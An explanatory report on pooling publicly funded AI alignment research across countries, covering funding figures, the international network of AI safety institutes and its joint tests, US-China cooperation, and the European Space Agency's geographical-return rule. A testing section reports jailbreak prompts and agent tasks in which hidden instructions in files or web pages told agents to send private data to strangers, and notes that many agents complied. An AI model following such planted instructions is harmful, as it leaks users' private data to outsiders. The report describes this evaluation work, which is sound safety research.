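# Coordinating publicly funded AI alignment research across countries

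## Publicly funded alignment research and the reasons to pool it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by feeding it examples and rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so a system that scores well in training may still have learned to pursue something they did not intend. Several governments now pay for alignment research, mostly through national AI safety institutes and research councils, and a few have begun to pool their money. Ways to pool this research range from exchanging results to jointly owning a laboratory.

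### What the money buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a grant fund called the Alignment Project, which made its first 60 awards in early 2026. AISI's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes the aim as AI that does what people intend, causes no harmful side effects and stays under human control. The projects are more varied than this aim suggests.

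LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, on the theory that a system with few goals of its own has less reason to deceive anyone. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply mechanism design, the theory of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to AI systems. They are interested in the fact that a developer can build an AI to forget things, which no employer can do with a person. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions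 training will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, to see whether developers could use this property to steer training.

If any of these succeeds, the result will be a design, a theorem or a training method that anyone in any country can use after reading the paper.

In this report, an AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, whatever its official name. AISI tests leading models before their release, advises officials, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers. Alignment is one of its seven listed research areas, which also include cyber misuse and the safeguards that companies build into their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute mainly tests models, helps regulators and joins the test exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,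 Evaluation and Science (the Network), but it also does some research. Institutes therefore spend less on alignment than their total budgets, often much less.

### Public and private sums in late 2026

The British figures are the largest. DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent department, planned £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards together (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spread that evenly over those four years, AISI's annual budget would rise by half, to £90 million.

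Only part of this is alignment money. The clearest figure is the Alignment Project's £27 million, which combines public and private contributions. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies and two British research funders, but also Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million, equivalent to the $7.5 million grant announced in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, so public money can account for at most £21.4 million. AISI has other grants, but they lean towards security. Its Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme according to the UK government, pays for work on topics such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. According to AISI's *Grants*, the awards are £50,000 to £200,000 per project and are open to researchers abroad.

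Canada gives a larger share to outside research. Its institute began with C$50 million over five years, and the government passed C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, for a programme on AI safety. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. "AI safety" here covers more than alignment in the sense above, and the projects include a tool for detecting disinformation campaigns and a study of the risks of companion chatbots. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes a commitment of about C$1 million to alignment specifically, which supports four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project at up to C$165,000 a year. The Government of Canada (2026), in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, promises C$50 million to expand the institute, again for a mixture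 of risk tracking, technical research and model evaluation.

Australia started later and with less money. According to a document tabled in the Australian Parliament, its institute will receive A$29.8 million over four years from 2025-26 and A$7.9 million a year after that. The first year's share was A$3.5 million, and Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reports that a senator asked why the funding was so modest compared with Britain's and Canada's. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a request to Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The stated purposes are faster innovation, foreign adoption of American AI and dominance over competitors, and it is unclear how much of the money would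 go to alignment research. Comparable figures for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have similar bodies, are harder to find.

Private donors now work on a different scale from public funders. In July 2026 a new non-profit called Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, all of it for alignment research apart from the cost of running the organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously AISI's chief scientist.

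The UK's extra £120 million is worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Resolution's grant, from one donor to one organisation, therefore matches the entire British increase, which also has to pay for testing and standards. At the same exchange rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

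### Why each country pays too little

The usual explanation for limited public funding is that alignment results are what economists call a public good. Many countries can use a result without using it up, and it is hard to exclude any of them once it is published. A government that funds the research bears the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

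Suppose two countries, A and B, could fund five research projects, each costing 10 million. Both countries benefit equally from each project, regardless of who pays. Later projects are worth less than earlier ones because the researchers take on the best ideas first.

| Project | Cost | Worth to each country | Worth to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
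| 4 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

If country A considered only its own benefit, it would fund only projects 1 and 2, since project 3 costs 10 and brings A only 8. Country B would do the same. But projects 3 and 4 are worth 16 and 12 to the two countries together, which is more than they cost. Acting separately, the countries therefore fund only two of the four projects worth funding.

If they agree to split the four projects, two each, each country pays 20 and receives 14 + 11 + 8 + 6 = 39, a net gain of 19. If each paid for one project without an agreement, each would gain 25 − 10 = 15, so the agreement makes both better off. But B can do even better by breaking it. If B pays nothing, A will still fund projects 1 and 2, because they are worth it to A alone. B then gains 25 instead of 19, and A is left with 25 − 20 = 5. A may foresee this and hesitate to sign. The problem gets worse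 with more countries. If the benefits of project 1 are divided among ten equal countries, each gets 2.8, less than the 10 it costs, so no country would fund even the best project by itself.

This is a deduction, and real governments may spend more or less than it predicts. A country that funds alignment research also gets benefits it can keep, such as trained people, officials who understand the technology and some standing with the companies that build it. Those private returns raise the numbers in the third column and explain why any country pays at all. The size of a country's stake also doesn't predict its spending very well. Most of the leading AI developers are American, yet the American centre's $11 million is a small fraction of AISI's budget. Domestic politics probably explains as much of that gap as any calculation about what other countries will do.

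A government can wait for a donor to fund alignment research, just as it can wait for another government, and a $160 million grant makes waiting easier. But waiting may be unwise. Resolution starts with a single funder, and a donor can change its priorities without any parliament's approval.

### Duplication, capture and overhead

Underfunding is the main reason to pool. Three other problems decide whether a particular way of pooling is any good.

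Duplication occurs when two funders pay for the same work, usually because neither knows what the other is doing. If three institutes each build software to run the same tests, two of them have probably wasted their money. AISI publishes its testing tool, Inspect, as open source so that others need not write their own. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may catch the first team's mistake. Duplication is also easy to assume without checking for it. Hünermund and Licht (2016), in *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*, note that 87% of public research spending in Europe in 2014 remained at the national level. They say the resulting patchwork leads to duplicated effort, but the 87% figure doesn't measure how much of the work overlapped.

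Capture happens when a public programme shifts towards the interests of a company, a host country or an established group of researchers. This can happen without anyone acting improperly. A fund that takes a fifth of its money from one AI developer, or an institute that depends on developers for early access to their models, may drift towards research questions those companies favour without anyone deciding that it should. Private money in a public fund is therefore a reason to check for capture, but it does not prove that capture has occurred.

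Overhead is the time and money spent running an arrangement rather than doing research: negotiating the rules, writing the call, reviewing proposals and auditing the grants. Much of it never appears in a budget because applicants bear it. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, so at least 740 teams spent time on proposals that weren't funded. Most of these teams went no further than the first stage, which limited the time lost, because AISI asked only 101 applicants for a full application.

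### The ladder from shared results to a joint laboratory

Countries can pool research in roughly five ways, from the loosest to the tightest.

1. Shared results. Each country funds its own research and passes on what it learns. The Network, which has no common budget, works at this level.
2. A virtual common pot. The countries issue one call for proposals and rank the applications in one list, but each pays only its own researchers.
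3. A real common pot. The countries merge their contributions and pay for the best proposals wherever the researchers are. A mixed pot does this with part of the money and runs the rest as a virtual pot.
4. A lead agency. One funder runs the evaluation, and sometimes the grants, on behalf of the others, as AISI does for the Alignment Project.
5. A joint laboratory. The countries own an institution together, with its own staff and equipment.

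The categories in this order overlap a little. "Lead agency" describes who runs a programme and "pot" describes where the money may go, so a lead agency can run either kind of pot. The lead agency still comes fourth because a government that lets a foreign agency choose projects on its behalf gives up the say it would have kept with a seat on a joint committee.

Moving up the ladder does not automatically prevent free-riding. Sharing results does not reduce it, since every country still sets its own budget and benefits from everyone else's findings. A real common pot can encourage it. Hünermund and Licht warn that governments may cut their national funding and rely on their partners' contributions, because their researchers can win grants from the pot regardless. In the two-country example, a contribution that B cannot easily withdraw would hold it to the bargain, and any arrangement above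 the first rung could include one or leave it out.

### Why the evidence is mostly European

Europe has tried most of these designs because it has many neighbouring countries, each with its own research ministry and budget, and a European Commission with money to encourage them to work together. No other region has a comparable record of programmes and reports on them. Eurostars, for example, a programme for small and medium-sized firms that do research, brought together 33 countries, five of them outside the EU. It had €472 million between 2008 and 2013, a quarter of it from the Commission, and a final evaluation followed in 2014.

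The record needs careful interpretation because these programmes funded other sciences, and often firms instead of academics. An arrangement that suited researchers who had years to work might be too slow for a field whose subject changes every few months. The evaluations also rarely had a control group of similar applicants who received no money, so evaluators usually could not tell how many of a programme's papers and partnerships would have come about anyway.

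Eurostars is an exception because it was a virtual pot. When one country's money ran out, good projects with partners there went unfunded while lower-ranked ones elsewhere got grants. Hünermund and the economist Dirk Czarnitzki could therefore compare funded firms with similarly ranked firms that had missed out for reasons unrelated to their quality. They found that grants to better-ranked projects created more jobs. An alignment fund does not exist to create jobs, so the size of that effect is of little use to its designers. The reasoning applies to alignment only if reviewers can tell in advance which projects will prove more useful. If they can, any rule that makes a fund skip its best proposals reduces the value of the research it supports.

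## The network of AI safety institutes, which has no common budget

Each institute in the Network pays for its own staff and computing, and the members exchange test questions, code and results. The Network gives no grants, so its members never have to decide which proposals to fund.

In a typical joint test, the members agree on a question, such as whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Korean. They pick tasks, mostly from public collections, and translate them. One or a few institutes run the tasks on the chosen models, and another language model grades the answers. Institutes with native speakers then grade the answers again by hand and note where the automated grader went wrong. The lead institute compares the grades, and the members publish a report together.

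Because the network has no common budget, its members don't have to negotiate a funding agreement, and one can skip an exercise without causing a shortfall in anyone's budget. But no member can oblige another to do anything.

### From AI safety to measurement

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the think tank CSIS. Its ten members first met in San Francisco that November. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Italy and Germany signed the summit's statement and could have joined, but neither was among the ten. The US was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In the Network's *Mission statement*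 (2024), the members promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

The launch came with research money, though not for alignment. The US government announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated material that people may mistake for the real thing (NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*). According to SIIA, a software trade association, three of the ten members (the US, South Korea and Australia) pledged the money together with philanthropic organisations. None of it was for an office to run the Network.

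In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made the UK its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers and officials attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. They attached no staff or budget to the coordinator's job.

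UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets out eight points the members agreed on and five questions that remain open. Most of the eight points are hard to dispute, for example that a test should have a clear purpose, that other people should be able to repeat it, and that a non-specialist should be able to understand the main findings. The first three open questions are whether a test should rest on a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when time and money are short, and how much they should publish if a detailed method could help someone misuse a model. The other two are how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it, and how flexible a standard report template should be. The San Diego participants also couldn't agree on the template.

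The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, for outside organisations that test AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how three institutes had by then each taken one of the open questions and written an answer. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what to disclose and France about priorities. Dividing the questions this way costs little and avoids duplication without a common fund. The members' next guides will focus on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

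### Three tests and what they found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They gave the same public tests to the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. They knew that two of the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to learn whether three institutes would get the same scores. Their scores differed. The results below come from the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The F1 score in the last column is higher when an answer includes the right words and lower when it includes wrong ones.

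| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, the institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers to find out why Singapore's score was so low. The cause was partly the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text and partly the limit on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points once the teams fixed both problems. On the reading test, no team had made a mistake, and the US and UK scores differed by more than nine points because the teams put different amounts of effort into getting a good performance. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

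If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had a wrong number and little reason to doubt it. This is the best evidence that the Network is worth its members' time, and it comes from three institutes doing the same work. Technical staff had to meet weekly, even though the test covered only school arithmetic and reading.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Australia repeated them in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese. Human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers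 acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Answers tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks.

The automated grader disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Usually the model had given a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could DNA-test a lock of another man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what state the hair had to be in. The grader passed this answer, and the human marker failed it. The Canadian team also found a problem with the prompts. One treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would have done nothing wrong.

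France contributed an internal benchmark for the cybersecurity part, and the UK ran it. This time the members had agreed on their prompts and settings beforehand, which they found shortened the review, according to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. In the part that Singapore led, two models faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. The two automated graders disagreed with the human markers on roughly 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according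 to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing or bungling a harmless task. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi answers, noticed that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and predicted that safety in Farsi would fall as the models improved. From the scores alone, without a Farsi speaker's reading of the transcripts, the agents would have seemed safer in Farsi.

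In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. The models solved almost no extra puzzles when the limit on the text they could produce was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Faults in the test set-up mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts on one set of puzzles and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle the instructions named a file that didn't exist, and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of it.

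The report is also inconsistent about which model got worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. Its statistical analysis shows that it was Model E, but its list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. Six institutes shared the analysis, which may be why no one caught the error.

The third joint test had 70 listed contributors, but nobody has published what their time cost. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search in November 2026 found no later joint test, so the Network may have gone more than a year without one.

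### Who runs the models

Members don't participate equally in the tests. Adan and colleagues coded the role of every institute in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run in any exercise. Since Canada is a wealthy country, national wealth can't be the whole explanation, and the published records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

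The division of labour has weaknesses even if everyone agreed to it. The automated graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the Network, and Kenya, which had the Kiswahili speakers, had no control over the graders. The Network's purpose is also to spread know-how, but an institute that only translates and marks doesn't learn to run the test by itself, so it will need the leaders again next time.

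### Why this is not alignment research

The three exercises measured how existing models behave and did not involve alignment research. A test can show that an agent leaks passwords without showing how to train one that doesn't. The consensus paper and the 2026 guide are also about measurement.

The Network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is also narrower than an alignment researcher would want. It mostly covers capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something. The members left out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to do it, along with tests of agents and deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, though they may cover these later. Propensity matters most for alignment, because a model that could deceive its users but never does so is close to what the researchers are trying to build. The third exercise came closer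 to measuring propensity by testing whether agents would carry out harmful requests, but its main purpose was to study how to run such tests.

Three members, the UK, Canada and Australia, pool money for alignment research through the Alignment Project, which is separate from the Network. The Network has no grant fund that the other seven members could join, and its published plans don't include one.

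Other governments can already read an institute's published papers, but a network could also share failed experiments, working code and early notice of what each institute plans to study, which papers usually leave out. The pilot shows how useful an exchange of code can be. Sharing would not be enough for alignment research, however, because it would not fix the underfunding.

### What allies keep to themselves

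Some test material is dangerous to share. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an institute needs questions and correct answers that would themselves be useful to that person. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but "selective disclosure" of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them, which would spoil the test. Governments can still share this material privately, as France did with its cybersecurity benchmark, but that requires trust between particular institutes and is harder when the material is classified.

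Companies impose a second limit by deciding who gets access to their unreleased models and on what terms, so an institute can't simply share a model with nine partners. The pilot and the second exercise used only models that anyone could download. The third included a closed model, but the report doesn't name any of the models, so readers can't tell which company's agent failed more than half its tests. This limit could be more serious for alignment research than for testing, because many alignment experiments need access to a model's internal workings and not just its answers.

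National aims also differ. When the Network published its consensus paper, the American institute announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. It described its aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Every government pursues its interests in international bodies, and the consensus paper contains nothing obviously partisan, but the statement makes it harder to assume that the ten members want the same thing from the Network.

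The US influences the Network without taking part in all of its work. It did not join the third exercise, but the testers used its software for one set of hacking puzzles, and the Network's guide builds on an American draft. Because the Network has no common budget, a member's influence depends largely on how much usable work it contributes. This favours institutes with many staff and gives small members little protection if a large one loses interest.

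### China and the problem of rivals

China is not a member of the network. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, an account of the meetings held in mid-2026, describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If China succeeds, two networks could develop separate testing methods, with little exchange between them.

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a new bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details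 (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). An incident channel may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't require the two countries to do research together.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of work against four dangers of cooperation. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

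Verification, which means checking a claim a country has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, looks fairly safe. Inspectors need to learn only whether the claim is true, although a visit to a data centre could reveal more. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also look fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers provided for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluations are riskier too, at least when they concern weapons or attacks on a country's own networks.

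By this reasoning, the Network's written guides would be easier to extend to China than its tests. But the published tests would have revealed very little, because they used mostly public questions and several used only open models. The objection applies mainly to tests of weapons knowledge, which none of the three joint exercises included.

Alignment research in the narrow sense isn't one of the four areas, and some of it would be safer to share than the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a safety technique that also made models more useful. A government that shared the next such method with a rival might also be improving the rival's models. A more encouraging precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices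 were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could likewise share a technique that stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without permission, as long as sharing it reveals nothing sensitive.

These are judgements about risk rather than measurements of it, and the paper doesn't estimate the benefits. Researchers have also cooperated more than their governments have. Since 2017, AI safety papers with American authors have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most have no foreign co-author.

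## Juste retour, the rule that each country gets its money back

Any joint fund must decide where to spend the shared money, a question that the Network avoids. Ministers answer to national parliaments, and a minister who sends money abroad should expect questions about how much of it came back. Juste retour, French for "fair return", is the principle that a country should get back, in grants or contracts, about what it paid in.

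Governments consider their financial return when deciding whether to fund shared programmes. The UK left Europe's rocket programme at the time of Ariane 5 because it judged the programme purely on its financial return, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament. Marco Fuchs, head of the German space company OHB, told a conference in 2023 that he had never seen a government spend substantial sums "without knowing if something comes back or not".

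Ten countries founded the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1975, and it now has 23 members. Its founding treaty includes the juste retour rule, which ESA calls geographical return, or geo-return.

### How ESA counts the return

ESA measures each country's return with a coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of the value of all contracts ÷ country's share of all contributions

A coefficient of 1 means that a country's share of contracts equals its share of contributions. Suppose a country pays €60 million of the €1,000 million that ESA collects, which is 6%. ESA spends part of the money on running itself and awards €850 million in contracts. The country's firms win €42.5 million of this, or 5%, so its coefficient is 5 ÷ 6, about 0.83.

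But ESA's Council, made up of the member governments, weights contracts by their technological interest, so ESA can't satisfy a country by giving its firms only routine work. Suppose that routine work counts at half its value, and that €100 million of the €850 million is routine. The weighted total is then €800 million. If €21 million of the country's contracts are routine, its weighted contracts are worth €32 million, or 4% of the total, and its coefficient falls to 0.67.

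A country with a coefficient of 1 still gets back less than it contributed, because the formula compares its share of contracts with its share of contributions. BELSPO, the Belgian federal science office, puts ESA's management costs at about 15%. At that rate, a country with a coefficient of 1 and an average mix of contracts gets back about 85 cents for each euro.

An annex to ESA's convention (FCDO, 1981) sets out the procedure. ESA calculates the coefficients cumulatively every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. The Council sets a minimum of at least 0.8. If a country is below the minimum at a review, ESA's Director General must propose ways to correct this within a year, keeping to the normal rules for awarding contracts. If the country is still short after that year, the Director General must make new proposals that put fixing the imbalance ahead of those rules, so ESA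 could in effect award work to a firm because of where it is.

The annex is still the basis of ESA's contracting regulations, which ESA revised from January 2025, but the working targets have changed. Since 1997 ESA has aimed for a set ratio by the end of each period, and its *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example. SpaceNews reported in November 2023 that members were guaranteed at least 85% of their contributions. ESA also sets separate minimums for different categories of programme, which may be why the published figures differ.

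In practice, members' returns are between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*. This range probably describes the lowest returns, or contracts divided by money paid in. It can't be the convention's coefficient for every member, because the shares of contracts and the shares of contributions each add up to 100%, so if some countries are below 1, others must be above it.

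About 80% of ESA members' money goes to optional programmes, such as rockets and telecommunications. The other 20% is compulsory, set in proportion to the size of each country's economy, and mostly pays for science. ESA calculates each country's return for each programme as well as overall, and a surplus in one programme can't make up for a shortfall in another. To decide which country a firm belongs to, ESA looks at where the firm has its registered office, makes decisions, does research and will carry out the work, and it sends auditors to check.

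### What the rule costs

The best-known criticism of the rule came in September 2024, in a report on European competitiveness that the EU commissioned from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. He wanted ESA to abandon geographical return, which he blamed for complicated manufacturing and slow decisions. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* quotes him as writing that Europe's rocket programmes had "failed to react" to changes in technology elsewhere. He attributed this failure to geographical return, complex decision-making and the lack of a rule favouring European suppliers.

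The usual example is Ariane 6, Europe's heavy rocket, which was late and expensive. Its builders blamed the fixed division of work. Pierre Godart, who ran the German arm of its manufacturer, ArianeGroup, told the 2023 conference that he couldn't replace a supplier that performed badly. Philippe Baptiste, then head of the French space agency, said that some subcontractors had raised their prices by almost 60% after the first 15 rockets. If the rule protects a supplier from being replaced, the supplier has less reason to keep its prices down.

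The example is ambiguous. An earlier opinion article in SpaceNews said that ESA had exempted Ariane 6 from geographical return and let industry concentrate the development work in one joint venture. If so, the rule explains the suppliers' prices better than it explains delays in designing the rocket. Godart was also answering criticism that his rocket was late, and France, which has Europe's largest space industry, could expect to win more work under open competition.

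None of these critics measured what the rule costs, and there appears to be no published estimate. The closest is an audit of the older Ariane 5, which found possible savings of about 5%, according to SpaceNews. Nobody attributed those savings to geographical return, and the rocket's main contractor warned that replacing any supplier would mean paying to test and approve new parts. A proper estimate would compare the winning bids with better ones that lost because of nationality. ESA may have records of some of those losing bids, but it often restricts a tender to firms from particular countries, so the excluded firms never bid.

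The rule also adds administrative work, and ESA acknowledges that it devotes "much time and effort" to meeting the requirements. Firms have to assemble teams with the right mix of nationalities, and governments hire staff to help their own firms win contracts. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, adds that the rule protects established national companies. This is a form of capture, since a government that is owed work will often want it to go to the firm it already has.

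### What the rule brings in

Defenders of geographical return say that without it ESA would have much less money to spend efficiently. Fuchs predicted a sharp drop in commitments. Walther Pelzer, the head of the German Space Agency, said that abolishing the rule would be the best way "to crash ESA", although he also wanted a smarter version of it. Both men represent Germany, which pays a lot into ESA and wins a lot of its contracts, but Pelzer's opinion matters because his agency helps decide whether Germany keeps paying.

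National governments paid €4.58 billion to ESA in 2022, according to *The Draghi Report* (2024) by ESPI, a space policy institute in Vienna. The EU's own space budget that year, including the part it passed on to ESA, was about €2.47 billion, so the EU would have had to almost triple its spending to replace the national money. ESPI's *Directors Perspective September 2024* (2024) criticised Draghi for proposing to remove the present system without a plan for significant new EU funding.

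In November 2025, with the rule still in place, ESA's members promised a record €22.3 billion. ESA (2025) calculated that this was 31% more than in 2022, or 17% after inflation. Spain doubled its contribution from €920 million to €1.85 billion. According to Altagrove's *Launchers, secure comms, LEO PNT*, Spain's minister, Diana Morant, made clear she expected Spanish industry to benefit. Baptiste, by then the French research minister, told the same meeting that Europe had to give up its "pipe dreams, starting with geographic return". France's share of the contributions fell from 18.94% to 16.58%.

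The timing doesn't prove that the rule brought in the money, because governments might have paid more in 2025 under almost any rule. Morant also talked at length about security, and Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget* points to the war in Ukraine and Europe's temporary dependence on foreign rockets.

British experience is better documented. The UK Space Agency, which spends 70–75% of its budget on ESA, commissioned RAND Europe and Ipsos to evaluate the investment. The agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025) reports that every £1 of public money brought £7.49 in direct benefits to the British economy, and that very few of the benefits could have been achieved outside ESA. The UK had worked for years to win more contracts, and its coefficient reached 0.99 at the end of 2024, according to the agency.

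An earlier evaluation, in 2022, estimated the return at £11.80 for each £1. Most of that came from spillovers to other firms, which the evaluation didn't date, and only about £2.50 was expected by 2036. The two estimates differ so much that they are a weak guide to the exact return. They also cover everything the UK gets from membership, including access to foreign partners and missions it couldn't afford alone, so neither shows how much the UK would have paid or gained if ESA had awarded every contract to the best bidder.

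ESA's convention also makes free-riding harder. A government that joins an optional programme can withdraw during a phase only if costs have risen more than 20% above the agreed budget, and it still has to pay its share of work already approved. Governments may find this commitment easier to accept when they know that most of the money will be spent at home.

### Letting the contest decide first

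In 2024 ESA's members set up a "Tiger Team" of officials, company representatives and agency staff to review the rule. That December the team recommended keeping geographical return but simplifying it. ESA would keep fewer separate tallies and run broader programmes, giving it more freedom to move work around while still balancing the total.

A more radical change was already under discussion for the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for companies developing new rockets. Governments usually pay in first, and ESA then divides the work to match. Under "fair contribution", ESA holds the competition first and governments adjust their payments to the results. Companies can choose their partners freely, but De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that ESA might still rearrange the subcontractors later if necessary.

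ESA invited proposals in March 2025 and shortlisted five companies in July. According to ESA's *European Launcher Challenge preselected challengers unveiled*, the next step was to discuss with the relevant governments what they would fund. European Spaceflight's *Over €900 Million Committed to European Launcher Challenge* reports that governments committed €902 million in November, most of it from the four countries with a company on the shortlist.

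| Country | Contribution, € million | Assigned to its own companies | Not yet assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 363.5 | 357.4 | 0 |
| France | 179.0 | 179.0 | 0 |
| Spain | 169.0 | 169.0 | 0 |
| UK | 144.0 | 21.7 | 112.3 |

About 93% of the money that governments had assigned to a company went to one from their own country, so the return was still close to exact even though ESA had dropped its usual juste retour constraint. The contest decided which companies were eligible, and then each government mostly paid for its own. An excellent company in a country that didn't want to pay would have struggled to get funding.

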